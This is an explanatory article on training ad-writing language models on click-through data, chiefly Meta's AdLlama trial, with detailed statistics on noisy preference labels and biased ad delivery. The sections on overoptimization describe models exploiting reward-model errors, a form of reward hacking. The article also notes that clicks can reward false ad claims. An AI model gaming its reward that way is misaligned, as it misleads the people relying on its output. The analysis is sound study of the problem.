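# Training language models on clicks and sales to write persuasive text

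## What are click and conversion rates, and how can they train a language model?

Companies that sell online advertising use language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, to write headlines, product titles and marketing messages. Some of these companies also record which versions people clicked on or bought from, and train the model to write more text like those.

Suppose a bookshop owner wants to advertise on Facebook. She types "Spend your weekend with a new book! Come visit the bookstore today." into Meta's ad-buying tool, and a language model offers her several rewordings. She can pick the ones she likes, edit them, ask for more or ignore them all, and up to five versions go out. Meta's delivery system then favours the versions that do best. Each time a version appears on someone's screen, Facebook records whether that person clicked. The example comes from *Improving Generative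 Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta staff about the rewording feature, which the company opened to advertisers in November 2023.

### The rates

An impression is one showing of an ad to one person. The click-through rate (CTR) is the number of clicks divided by the number of impressions. A conversion is a purchase, sign-up or other action the advertiser wants, and the conversion rate (CVR) is the number of conversions divided by the number of clicks. Multiplying the two rates gives the click-through conversion rate (CTCVR), the share of impressions that lead to both a click and a conversion.

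Suppose the bookshop's ad gets 100,000 impressions, 3,100 clicks and 62 purchases. Its CTR is 3.1%, its CVR is 2% and its CTCVR is 0.062%.

Companies define these rates differently. *CTR-Driven Ad Text Generation via Online Feedback Preference Optimization* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Alibaba's shopping platform, divides clicks by "page views", which gives much the same result. Definitions of the conversion rate differ more. Jiang and colleagues define it as purchases per impression, so the bookshop's conversion rate would be 0.062% by their definition and about 32 times higher, 2%, by the other definition.

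Jiang and colleagues treat the conversion rate as the true goal and CTR as a stand-in for it. They trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a steady signal. The bookshop, for example, gets fifty clicks for every sale.

### From predicting words to writing what people prefer

A language model begins with pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is poor at answering requests. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the later stages of training, Lambert (2025) compares how two models respond to an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pre-trained version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, gives George W. Bush's name and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an Arizona senator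 and an executive order. Tülu 3, a model with further training, gives the name and the dates of his two terms, then stops.

The simplest form of further training is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect examples of the task done well and train the model to imitate them, using the same next-word prediction as before. For ads, an example might be a merchant's original line paired with a good rewrite. The model ends up writing like its examples, but the training gives it no information about whether one rewrite would have sold more books than another.

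Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds that comparison. People read two answers to the same request and mark the better one. Developers use these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs a single number. Then the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning (RL) makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use a reward model because human raters could not keep up with everything the language model writes during RL. OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, which set the pattern for RLHF, used 31,000 prompts in its RL stage.

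### When the rater is a click count

In the advertising systems, click records replace paid raters. After two versions of an ad run, developers mark the one with the higher CTR as the better text, and the two form a preference pair. Jiang and colleagues describe each impression as a small piece of human feedback, so that "thousands of humans" rate every ad. The rest of the RLHF process stays mostly the same.

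Unlike a paid rater, who reads both texts and answers a question about them, a Facebook user may see only one version of an ad. The preference is calculated afterwards by comparing the click rates of two groups of users. Developers can instruct paid raters to mark down false claims, but if a false claim draws more clicks than a true one, the text containing it becomes the preferred one unless someone filters the pairs. Clicks also depend on things other than the text, such as the photo and the audience, so the two versions in a usable pair must differ only in wording. Collecting clicks is also slow, and somebody has to pay to show the texts.

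Jiang and colleagues place their method somewhere between RLHF and RL with verifiable rewards, where a program checks, for example, the answer to a mathematics problem. This slightly overstates how close clicks are to a verifiable reward, because a correct answer is the actual goal of a mathematics problem, while they describe CTR as a proxy for sales.

### From pairs to scores

To turn wins and losses into scores, developers mostly use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each text a score r, and makes the probability that text A beats text B the logistic function of the difference between their scores:

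P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.7, the difference is 0.5 and the probability is 62%. Equal scores give 50%. Scores of 11.2 and 10.7 also give 62% because the formula uses only the difference, so a single score does not determine a CTR.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded results as probable as possible. It does this by reducing the total penalty across all pairs, where the penalty for each pair is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual winner. With the scores above, the penalty is 0.47 if A won and 0.97 if B did. A preference pair records which version won but not by how much, so a win by 3.1% to 3.0% counts as much as one by 3.1% to 1.0%, unless the developers weight the pairs, as Chen and colleagues do.

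### Reward minus penalty

With a reward model in hand, the RL stage tries to make this quantity as large as possible:

average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is the prompt (the owner's original ad), y is the text the model writes, π is the model in training, and π₀ is the model it started from, usually the SFT version. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over texts that the trained model writes. The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which training has made a text more or less likely. The divergence is zero when the two models behave identically and large when the trained model often writes texts that the starting model would almost never have written. The coefficient β sets how heavily training penalizes this divergence.

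The reward term trains the model to do more than imitate the examples it saw in SFT. The KL penalty keeps it from producing text unlike anything in the reward model's training data, where the scores mean little. Jiang and colleagues also subtract a term for length, because their model tended to write ads that were too long.

Lambert derives an exact solution to the objective, in which the best model writes each text with a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · e^(r/β). Suppose the starting model was equally likely to write A and B, and their scores were 1.2 and 0.7. At β = 1, the best model writes A about 1.65 times as often as B. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.1, it writes A about 148 times as often, even though the reward model's scores imply only a 62% chance that A is the better ad.

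### PPO, GRPO and DPO

Three algorithms for pursuing this objective recur in the advertising papers and in the wider field.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) has the model write texts, scores them with the reward model and compares the scores with those a helper network predicted. It then makes words more likely if they led to a higher score than predicted, and less likely if they led to a lower one. PPO also limits how far a single update can usefully change any word's probability, which keeps training stable.

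Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, removes the helper network. The model writes a group of headlines for the same prompt, and training makes a headline more likely only if it scores above the group's average. This saves memory but requires more headlines per prompt.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model directly on the recorded comparisons, without a separate reward model or newly generated texts. Solving the formula above for r gives a text's score as β times the logarithm of π(y|x) / π₀(y|x), plus a term that cancels out in comparisons between texts for the same prompt. DPO puts this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and adjusts the model to make the winners more probable relative to the losers.

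DPO needs less memory and computation than RLHF, according to *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025). PPO produces better results than DPO when developers tune it carefully, according to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025). Lambert agrees that DPO is "a hair behind", and adds that the choice of data often matters far more than the choice of algorithm.

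A difference that may matter more for ads is that standard DPO learns only from recorded pairs, which here are texts that real people have seen. PPO and GRPO learn from texts the model has just generated, and the only evidence of how people would respond to those is the reward model's prediction. Chen and colleagues chose DPO partly because click results are delayed and noisy, which makes an explicit reward model hard to train. Jiang and colleagues did train a reward model, and used it with PPO to produce AdLlama, Meta's ad-writing model.

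### Overoptimization

Every reward model makes mistakes, and RL is strong enough to exploit them. Overoptimization means raising the reward model's score by exploiting its errors, so that progress toward the real goal stops or reverses. In the typical case Lambert describes, the training score keeps climbing while an independent measure of quality peaks and then falls. This differs from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model earns higher scores on new prompts as well as old ones, but the score is an imperfect measure of the real goal.

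Researchers at Anthropic demonstrated the effect in 2022. They split a set of human preferences in half, trained one reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train the language model. After about 150,000 training samples, higher scores from that reward model no longer meant higher scores from the other. At Meta, Jiang and colleagues saw the effect in the ads themselves. They could reliably raise the reward score with PPO, but past a certain point the ads became repetitive or irrelevant.

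A stronger KL penalty reduces overoptimization but may lengthen training. Lambert considers overoptimization unavoidable as long as the reward comes from a learned model. In advertising, the reward model's score stands in for clicks and clicks stand in for sales, so even a perfect predictor of clicks would leave a gap between clicks and sales.

### Ranking, selecting and training

Platforms also use click data in ways that don't train the model that writes the text, and descriptions of "AI that optimizes ads for clicks" often don't distinguish these uses from training.

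When Facebook has many ads it could show to one person, a ranking system uses past behaviour to choose among them. This changes who sees each ad but not its wording. Selection chooses among finished versions of the same ad. Meta's Multiple Text Options feature lets an advertiser enter versions written by hand, and the platform tests which one engages people best. A reward model can do a similar job before the ad runs. For example, the language model writes sixteen headlines, the reward model scores them, and only the top one is used. Engineers call this best-of-N sampling, and Lambert stresses that it does not modify the language model. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) points out that the same reward model can serve either for this kind of selection or as the target of RL. A company that has built a reward model from clicks has therefore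 not necessarily used it to train a language model.

Training a language model on clicks changes the model itself, while using clicks only to rank or select its texts does not. The difference shows when the model writes a headline for a shop that has never advertised, without the click records or the reward model. If the company used clicks only to rank or select, the model writes what it would have written anyway. If the company trained the model on clicks, what the model learned from past campaigns shapes the new headline too. Rejection sampling therefore counts as training, because developers pick the best-scoring texts, as in best-of-N, but then fine-tune the model on them.

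One use can also supply data for another. The pairs used to train Meta's reward model came from the logs of Multiple Text Options, where advertisers had been testing different versions of their own text by hand.

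## How much can a click count tell a model about a text?

A CTR measures how a whole ad did with the people who saw it, and the text is only one part of the ad. If the bookshop runs a dull line under a charming photo and a rival runs a better line under an unappealing photo, the dull line may well get more clicks. A discount, a keener audience or a better place on the screen can have the same effect.

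These other influences are large. Jiang and colleagues ran a trial on 34,849 advertisers, whose lifetime CTRs beforehand averaged 2.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. The difference in the trial was only about 0.2 points, between 3.1% and 3.3%. Industry matters too, since business-to-business advertisers had a CTR about a third lower than advertising and marketing firms, even after adjusting for each advertiser's past CTR.

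A model trained to predict raw CTR can therefore do well by recognizing what an ad is selling, while learning little about how to word it. Jiang and colleagues trained a reward model this way, and it was worse at ranking similar texts than one trained on pairs. When two texts share an image, a title and targeting criteria, these shared features raise or lower both rates together, so comparing the rates removes most of their influence. Some remains, because a line about cats may win only when the photo shows a cat. Chance and any difference between the people who saw each version can also affect the comparison.

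### How often the better text wins

Suppose one version of the bookshop's ad has a true CTR of 3.1% and another has 3.3%, where the true CTR is the rate each would settle at after an unlimited number of showings. Jiang and colleagues required at least 2,000 impressions before a text could enter their training data, so give each version 2,000. On average the two get 62 and 66 clicks, but chance typically moves each count by about eight. The standard error of the difference between the two rates is

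√(0.031 × 0.969 / 2,000 + 0.033 × 0.967 / 2,000) ≈ 0.0056

That is 0.56 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the texts, so the better text comes out ahead only about 64% of the time.

The usual standard for a reliable test is 80% power at the 5% level, meaning an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference when a gap of this size exists. The number of impressions each text needs is

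(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.031 × 0.969 + 0.033 × 0.967) / 0.002² ≈ 121,600

Comparing the texts by purchases takes far more impressions. If 2% of clicks lead to a purchase, the purchase rates are 0.062% and 0.066% of impressions, and the same formula gives about 6.3 million impressions per text. With 2,000 impressions, each text would bring in about one purchase.

Training data can tolerate more error than a single test can. A label with a 64% chance of being right is still more likely to be right than wrong, and chance errors partly cancel over many pairs. But noise makes a reward model harder to assess. If all the pairs were like this one, a model that always picked the better text would agree with only 64% of the recorded results.

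Chen and colleagues used DPO to train a model on 50,000 pairs from live tests at Alibaba, each made up of a generated title and the human-written title it had beaten. The model's titles won only 42.1% of their comparisons with human-written ones. Suspecting noisy labels, the researchers split the pairs by how many page views the item had received, trained a model on each group, and checked how often each model preferred the winner in a separate set of high-traffic pairs. The model trained on items with at most 100 views preferred the winner 52.3% of the time, barely better than chance. The figure was 54.9% for items with 101 to 500 views and 57.6% for items with more than 500, although only a small fraction of items had that much traffic.

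### Lucky winners

Noise also makes winning texts look better than they are, because picking the text with the best result favours lucky texts as well as good ones. Statisticians call this overestimate the winner's curse. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) show in *Valuing Winners* that it arises even when the experiment assigns people perfectly at random.

In the bookshop example, the winning text's measured lead at 2,000 impressions averages 0.47 points, but its true lead averages only 0.06 points because the worse text wins so often. Keeping only statistically significant results makes the exaggeration worse, because at this sample size a lead must reach about 1.1 points to be significant, more than five times the true gap. About one in six of those significant winners would be the worse text. *MUSE* (2025), a paper on experiment design, cites earlier work showing that totals based only on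 significant A/B tests also overstate the combined benefit.

Another of Chen and colleagues' experiments shows how easily luck can be mistaken for quality. They tested several generated titles per item against the human-written one, across a million items. The more titles they tried per item, the more often at least one beat the human-written title. They took this as a sign that variety helps, but luck would produce the same pattern. If every title were equally good, at least one of five would beat the human-written title for 83% of items, and at least one of ten for 91%. The share of generated titles that won fell as the number per item rose.

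How much this harms training depends on the method. Under the standard Bradley–Terry loss, a wrong winner harms training, but an exaggerated lead does no extra damage. Chen and colleagues give a pair more weight when the recorded gain is larger, and large gains are often due to luck. They partly offset this by halving the weight of any pair whose order did not repeat in a parallel control group.

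An advertiser who only wants to choose a text can sensibly pick the one with the highest observed rate. Berman and colleagues found that this worked well for minimizing the loss from a wrong choice. Predicting how the chosen text will do is harder, and none of the corrections they simulated was best in every case. Cross-fitting, which picks the winner on one part of the data and estimates its performance on another, removed the bias best when the options were nearly equal.

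### Who sees which version

The calculations so far assume that both versions reach similar people, which is often false on an advertising platform. Facebook's ranking system favours ads that a person is likely to respond to, so two versions can reach different people even if the advertiser requested the same audience for both. Marketing researchers call this divergent delivery.

Braun and Schwartz (2024), in *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong*, documented it in a recruitment campaign they ran with the City of Detroit in 2018. They used Facebook's testing tool to compare 14 ads. Twelve combined three jobs, two headlines and two styles of copy, and the other two were public service announcements. The audience was people aged 18 to 40 within 20 miles of City Hall, and the tool randomly made each person eligible for one ad. Over three weeks, 96,150 people saw the ads a total of 533,161 times.

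The ads reached different audiences even though eligibility to see them was random. Women made up 52.2% of the audience of the ads for domestic violence officers, but 47.4% of the audience of the ads for patrol officers. Those ads differed in their pictures as well as their words, so this gap can't be attributed to the text alone. But the style of the copy also affected the audience, which was 50.3% female for emotional copy and 49.2% female for rational copy, a difference that would rarely arise by chance (p = 0.001).

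A one-point difference in gender mix would hardly change a CTR. Braun and Schwartz are concerned that Facebook reports only a few traits to advertisers, including gender, while its algorithm relies on many others. They use an invented example to show how much this could distort a result. An ad about words and an ad about numbers go to two types of people, "Poets" and "Quants". The figures below are the responses each ad causes, in arbitrary units.

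| | Response among Poets | Response among Quants | Quants' share of viewers | Overall response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words ad | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers ad | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

The Words ad does better with both types, but the Numbers ad wins overall because the platform showed it mostly to Quants, who respond more to both ads. If Quants had made up 57% of viewers for each ad, Words would have won by 23 to 20. In Braun and Schwartz's simulations, divergent delivery distorted results most when some people responded more than others and the types also preferred different ads, and it did not distort them when everyone responded alike.

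The Detroit study could check only the traits Facebook disclosed. Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), all but one of whom worked for Meta at least part-time, used Meta's internal data in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*. They compared audiences in 181,890 A/B tests on 86 characteristics, including 72 numbers that Meta uses to summarize a person for ad targeting. In 22% of the comparisons, the two audiences differed by more than 0.2 standard deviations, a common threshold for a meaningful difference.

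Many of those advertisers had deliberately given the versions different audiences or budgets. But the imbalance persisted among 46,912 tests whose versions had the same goal, target audience, budget and bidding. The share of comparisons above the threshold was 14.4% when the goal was conversions and 5.1% when it was awareness. Meta's Lift tests, which measure an ad's incremental effect by withholding it from a random group, had almost no imbalance (0.16%). But as Braun and Schwartz point out, measuring each ad against its own control group still leaves two ads with different audiences.

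Braun and Schwartz thought platforms would not let experimenters switch off divergent delivery, because it makes money. Burtch and colleagues show that an advertiser can at least reduce it by asking Meta to reach as many people as possible, fixing where the ads appear, and showing each person the ad about once. Only 20 past tests met their strictest criteria, and those had little or no imbalance. *The Influence of the Vocal Few* (2026), a study of how comments under a social media post affect behaviour, used similar settings for its field experiment.

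### What this means for a reward model

AdLlama's preference pairs come from Multiple Text Options, a Facebook ad feature designed to get results for advertisers rather than to run a controlled experiment. MarTech's *Responsive ads come to Facebook with Multiple Text Optimization* reported at the feature's launch that Facebook's system "dynamically serves up the combination it determines will deliver the best results". Jon Loomer's *How Many Primary Text Variations Should You Provide?* quotes a Meta prompt telling advertisers that more text options help "personalize your ad for each person who sees it".

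Jiang and colleagues compare pairs of ads that are identical except for the body text. Facebook chooses who sees each ad, so the two ads in a pair may reach different people even when their targeting criteria are the same. Each pair therefore shows only that one text did better with its viewers than the other did with its own. The paper's claim that the difference in CTR can be attributed directly to the text is too strong.

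This may be good enough for Meta's purposes, because AdLlama writes ads for the same system that produced its training data. Braun and Schwartz accept that an ad buyer who wants to predict results on the same platform may want the test to include the platform's targeting, provided the algorithm doesn't change in the meantime. The bias matters more for anyone who wants to use the reward model elsewhere or learn which wording persuades people.

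More data would remove chance errors but not the bias. If Facebook regularly shows emotional copy to people who click on a lot of ads, the reward model will learn to score emotional copy too highly, even with millions of pairs. Jiang and colleagues do not estimate how large this effect is. As a simpler safeguard, Alibaba's test showed users each of an item's titles with equal probability.

### Stray clicks and repeated showings

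Some clicks have nothing to do with the text, such as accidental taps while scrolling and clicks by automated programs. If these are equally common for both versions, they add noise but leave the gap between the CTRs unchanged. If they added half a percentage point to each of the bookshop's CTRs, making them 3.6% and 3.8%, detecting the difference would take about 140,000 impressions per text instead of 121,600. If one version ran more often in places where people tap by mistake, the stray clicks would also raise its CTR more than the other's. Jiang and colleagues give no figure for accidental or automated clicks, so the effect of these clicks on AdLlama's training data is unknown.

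Repetition can also affect CTR, because people may tire of an ad they have already seen, which advertisers call creative fatigue. Suppose both bookshop texts lose half their CTR on a second showing. If everyone sees the better text twice, its CTR averages about 2.5%, which is lower than the 3.1% for the weaker text shown once. The size of that drop is invented, but Burtch and colleagues warn that the number of impressions per person can differ between versions when nobody caps it. None of the tests in their sample kept strictly to one impression per person.

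In Detroit, the average person saw their assigned ad about 5.5 times in three weeks. At that rate, 2,000 impressions would reach about 360 people. The bookshop calculation treated every impression as a separate person, so the real uncertainty is probably larger if people saw the ad repeatedly.

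## How did Meta train AdLlama on clicks, and what did its trial show?

A single bookshop will never collect enough clicks to train a language model, but Meta can pool tests from many advertisers. Jiang and colleagues assembled about 7 million preference pairs this way, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train AdLlama, which suggests rewordings in Meta's Text Generation tool. They call the method reinforcement learning with performance feedback (RLPF), which is RLHF with click-through rates in place of human raters. They then compared AdLlama with an older model in a ten-week trial.

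### The models before AdLlama

Meta had already trained two models for the tool by supervised fine-tuning. Imitation LLM v1 was a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 Chat, the open chatbot model Meta released in 2023. It was trained on ads rewritten by the 70-billion-parameter version, which Meta's staff prompted with copywriting instructions such as "make actionable" or "pose as a question". For Imitation LLM v2, they added rewrites by people. Jiang and colleagues found that the machine-written examples were more creative but more likely to contain made-up details, while the human ones were often better written but less varied.

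Neither model learned which rewrites drew clicks. AdLlama, also built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, was Meta's attempt to add that.

### Seven million pairs

The click data came from Multiple Text Options, the feature in which advertisers enter several versions of their own text. Jiang and colleagues kept English ads with 100 to 1,000 characters of body text and at least 2,000 impressions on Facebook. They paired versions that differed only in the body text.

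The impression minimum removes the noisiest results, but it probably removes some bad texts too. Multiple Text Options shows better-performing versions more often, so a weak one may never reach 2,000 impressions. The reward model would then be trained on few examples of text that people ignored.

As the previous section explained, pairs worked better than raw CTRs for training the reward model. The lifetime CTRs of the advertisers in the trial had a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If wording typically moves an ad's CTR by 0.2 points, it accounts for roughly 0.8% of the variation a raw-CTR model has to predict (0.2² / 2.2²), so the model gains little by learning about wording. PPO needs a reward model that has learned about wording, because its scores have to distinguish good rewrites of an ad from bad ones.

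### What 57% accuracy is worth

On pairs it had not seen in training, the finished reward model picked the recorded winner about 57% of the time, compared with 50% expected from random guessing.

Part of the shortfall comes from noisy labels. If the labels were right 64% of the time, as in the earlier bookshop example, a model that picked the truly better text 75% of the time would score

0.75 × 0.64 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 57%

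With labels that are right 80% of the time, the same 57% would mean that the model picks the better text about 62% of the time. So AdLlama's reward model was probably better than its headline accuracy, by an amount that depends on how many impressions the typical pair had and how far apart the texts were. (Both calculations assume that the model's mistakes are unrelated to the mistakes in the labels.)

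A weak signal can also add up over training. Suppose that opening with a question does help, and that the reward model scores the question version higher for 57% of prompts. Over 1,000 prompts, the question version would score higher about 570 times. Chance would typically move that count by about 16 in either direction, so it would almost never fall below 500. PPO makes small changes in response to very many scores, so on balance it would push the model towards questions.

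The averaging only reduces errors that differ from one prompt to the next. If the reward model has a bias that is the same for every prompt, such as one caused by Facebook's targeting, more training will make the problem worse.

### Training, and when to stop

Jiang and colleagues drew the prompts for PPO from a set of about 5.5 million human-written ad texts. AdLlama rewrote each one, the reward model scored the rewrite, and PPO pushed up

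r(x, y) − β · KL − α · length(y)

This is the earlier objective with the length penalty written out. Here length(y) is the number of tokens in the rewrite, and α sets the penalty for each token.

The reward model had learned only from human-written text, but in this stage it scored machine-written text. Meta used the score for each rewrite without first checking that rewrite against real clicks. Jiang and colleagues describe this as a single round of offline RL, meaning that the model learned from old records and got no new results during training.

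Because of the overoptimization described earlier, Meta's researchers had to choose a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved during training, from before the text got worse. To choose it, they used an evaluation reward model, trained on a different part of the data, and asked people to compare a small number of outputs.

A second reward model is good at catching errors that come from the particular pairs used to train the first. It is much less useful for detecting a bias in the whole dataset, because both models would share it. The human raters could catch text unrelated to the product, but a small set of comparisons is unlikely to reveal subtler problems.

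Jiang and colleagues give no figures for the decline, but a later paper by researchers at Meta and the University of Michigan does for a related system. In *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing*, Lee, Samson and colleagues (2026) had a language model revise ad text repeatedly, each time guided by a ranking model trained on past A/B tests. They scored the results with that ranker and with an independent one trained on separate tests. After one round, the independent ranker's average score had risen by 0.36, which corresponds to beating the unrevised text in about 59% of comparisons. After three rounds, the gain had shrunk to 0.16. The guiding ranker's average score peaked after two rounds, when the independent ranker's was already falling. Lee and colleagues stopped at one round for their live tests.

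### The trial

From 16 February to 25 April 2024, Meta randomly assigned 34,849 US advertisers to one of two models in its Text Generation tool. AdLlama generated suggestions for 17,217 of them, and Imitation LLM v2 did so for the other 17,632. The advertisers created about 640,000 text variations in total.

| Outcome | Imitation LLM v2 | AdLlama | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTR, adjusted for advertiser differences | about 3.1% | about 3.3% | +6.7% (p = 0.0296) |
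| CTR, unadjusted | 3.04% | 3.44% | +13% (p = 0.0046) |
| Text variations per advertiser | 16.8 | 19.9 | +18.5% (p < 0.01) |

In absolute terms, the adjusted gain is about two extra clicks per 1,000 impressions.

Jiang and colleagues rightly lead with the smaller of the two CTR gains, which comes from an adjusted analysis. The unadjusted figure divides all the clicks in each group by all the impressions, so large accounts dominate it. Advertisers averaged about 16 million lifetime impressions before the trial, with a standard deviation of more than 140 million, so some accounts were far larger than average. If AdLlama's group happened to contain a few large advertisers with attractive products, its CTR would have been higher even without AdLlama. The adjusted analysis reduces this problem by controlling for each advertiser's past CTR, industry, budget and experience with the platform.

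Even the adjusted result is imprecise. The reported standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.7% to 13.2%. AdLlama probably raised CTR, but gains of 2% and 11% are both compatible with the data.

Other parts of the analysis make the result more credible. Several alternative statistical models gave nearly the same estimate. The researchers reported the larger of two standard errors, although the smaller one, about a quarter of the size, would have made the result look far more certain. When they analysed clicks and impressions separately, they found more clicks per advertiser (p = 0.0023) and no detectable change in impressions, so the higher click-through rate did not come from AdLlama's ads being shown less.

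### What the 6.7% compares

The 6.7% gain is relative to another language model. The trial had no group of advertisers working without AI suggestions, so it can't show whether AdLlama's text beats what advertisers would have written themselves, or by how much.

It is also hard to tell which part of the new training produced the gain. AdLlama differed from Imitation LLM v2 in its use of click data, RL, a length penalty and a human check on the final checkpoint. It would have been useful to give a third group a model trained only to imitate the winning texts from the same 7 million pairs. If that model had done as well as AdLlama, the data would explain the gain, and RL would have added little. Jiang and colleagues present the trial as a measure of the effect of RL, which is more than a comparison of these two models can show.

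A suggestion ran only if an advertiser selected it, and the advertiser could edit it first. The trial therefore measured AdLlama's suggestions after thousands of advertisers had rejected the ones they disliked, so it is weak evidence of how AdLlama's text would perform if Meta published it automatically. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that their training ignored the advertisers' selection, and propose that a future reward model weight a text's CTR by the chance that an advertiser will choose it.

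Advertisers made about the same number of ads in both groups but used more versions of each ad with AdLlama. Jiang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that advertisers liked its suggestions. More versions also give Facebook's delivery system more to choose from, so CTR could rise even if the average AdLlama text were no better than the average text from the old model.

A rough estimate suggests that this effect is small. Suppose advertisers ran three versions of each ad with the old model, and AdLlama led them to write a fourth version for half of their ads, an increase of about 17%. Suppose also that the true CTRs of an ad's versions follow a bell curve and that Facebook always finds the best one. On average, the best of three lies 0.85 standard deviations above the mean and the best of four lies 1.03 above it, so the added versions would be worth about 0.09 standard deviations. To account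 for the whole gain of 0.2 percentage points, versions of the same ad would need a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. That is as large as the spread between entire advertisers with different products, photos and audiences, and wording alone could hardly make that much difference. The estimate leaves out one benefit of having more versions, because Facebook can also match different texts to different people. A trial that fixed the number of versions per ad would settle the question.

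Jiang and colleagues call the gain a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, but the trial's main outcome was clicks. With 100,000 impressions, the bookshop would get about 3,300 clicks instead of 3,100. If the 200 extra visitors buy at the usual rate of 2%, it sells four more books. If they clicked out of curiosity and buy nothing, the shop makes no extra sales, and it still has to pay for the 200 visits if it is charged by the click.

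Meta ran the trial on its own product and earns its money from the ads, and all the authors are current or former Meta employees. The trial was large and randomized, and its modest result was carefully reported, so these ties are no reason to dismiss it. But it is only one trial, and it used Llama 2, which is several generations behind current models. A better starting model may leave less for click training to improve, or it may learn more from the clicks, and the trial didn't test which is true.

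Jiang and colleagues list limitations that include creativity, following an advertiser's instructions about tone, and the variety of ads that Facebook users see, but they don't list the accuracy of the rewritten ads.

### A test against human writers

Lee and colleagues ran the comparison with human text that the AdLlama trial lacked, though with a different kind of system. They used click and open records only to train the ranker. For each human-written starting text, the language model wrote five alternatives, the ranker ordered them, and the language model used that order to write five more. The ranker then sorted all ten. The researchers repeated this many times and sent the best candidate from each run to human reviewers. This is selection with an extra round of feedback, because the language model itself was not trained.

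In the main test, Meta sent a promotional email to 5.1 million people in 50 versions, 10 by human writers and 40 by the system. People opened the best AI version 45.1% more often than the best human one, and the top six versions were all AI-written. In two smaller tests, of a push notification and another email, the AI's leads were 46.7% and 36.2%.

These numbers are much larger than AdLlama's 6.7%, but they compare the best of 40 AI texts with the best of 10 human ones. Even if both groups were equally good, we would expect the best of 40 to come out ahead by about 0.6 standard deviations. Only 22 of the 50 versions beat the human average, and at least two of those were by human writers, so no more than half of the AI texts did better than an average human one. The system produced many texts, and its live test was large enough to find the few excellent ones.

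Using the ranker without the live test would have failed. The version the ranker put first finished 43rd out of 50 in the test, and the version that won was 19th in its ranking. None of its top ten beat the best human text, but its top 30 included five of the six versions that did. Lee and colleagues conclude that such a model can help build a list of candidates but shouldn't choose among them.

This result raises doubts about AdLlama's method, which relies on a reward model built on the same principle. However, Lee and colleagues trained the ranker for their main email test on one advertiser's past experiments, whereas Jiang and colleagues had 7 million pairs from across Facebook. PPO also averages over a huge number of scores instead of relying on the score of a single text. Still, the email test shows how wrong a reward model can be about the text it scores highest, and PPO trains the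 language model to write text that the reward model scores highly.

Every AI version in the email study's live tests had gone through the ranker, so the tests can't separate the ranker's contribution from that of the underlying language model. Lee and colleagues report opens and other engagement, but no sales data.

### What Meta has built since

Meta still presented RLPF as a method in current use more than a year after the trial. *Improving Meta Generative Ad Text using Reinforcement Learning* (Nikulkov, 2025), a talk at the QCon software conference in San Francisco on 18 November 2025, covered the use of RLPF in Facebook's ad-text system. Nikulkov co-wrote the AdLlama paper and leads RL work in Meta's generative advertising group. In his abstract, he promised to explain how to collect preference data, train reward models and keep training stable in a working product, but he named no successor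 to AdLlama and gave no new results.

The tools have spread widely. On an earnings call in mid-2025, Meta (2025) told investors that a "meaningful percent" of its advertising revenue came from campaigns using at least one generative AI feature. Its finance chief, Susan Li, also reported "strong results" from the text tools, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Social Media Today's *Meta improves AI image generation tools for advertisers* reported that more than 8 million advertisers were using at least one of the generative tools by July 2026. These figures all measure use, and a campaign with AI-written text can earn Meta money even if the text itself brings in nothing extra.

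In June 2026 Meta extended text generation to the words inside an ad's image. PPC Land (2026) reported that the feature uses past ad performance to suggest different angles for a message. Meta also began testing a tool that shows advertisers which of their ads are doing well and why, uses this to generate new ones, and helps test them. Meta described this as "closing the loop between what's performing and what comes next" in a statement quoted in Social Media Today's *Meta launches advanced AI ad features*.

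This may be the next step Jiang and colleagues had proposed, in which the clicks on AdLlama's own ads would feed back into its training, but Meta's public descriptions don't make clear whether it is. Meta could be retraining a text model on fresh results, which would be online RL, or putting an advertiser's recent results into the prompt of a fixed model, much as Lee and colleagues did with their rankings. The advertiser would see the same thing either way. Prompting is the simpler explanation.

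Some of Meta's more striking advertising results come from models that choose which ads people see and don't write any text. Meta reported that one of these, the Adaptive Ranking Model, raised CTR by 5% and conversions by 3% among the users it targeted. Meta launched the model on Instagram in late 2025 and describes it as "LLM-scale". Another, the Generative Recommender, is based on a language model. Li called the system "a paradigm shift" in July 2026, according to MediaPost's *Meta Boosts Advertising In Q2, Tries To Reassure Investors On AI*. Meta also said in June 2026 that advertisers now earn an average of $4.13 in revenue per dollar spent, 25% more than in 2022. PPC Land notes that this estimate is based on randomized experiments, which makes it better evidence about sales than a click count. But it covers the whole advertising system, so better targeting could explain the rise even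 if the text didn't improve.

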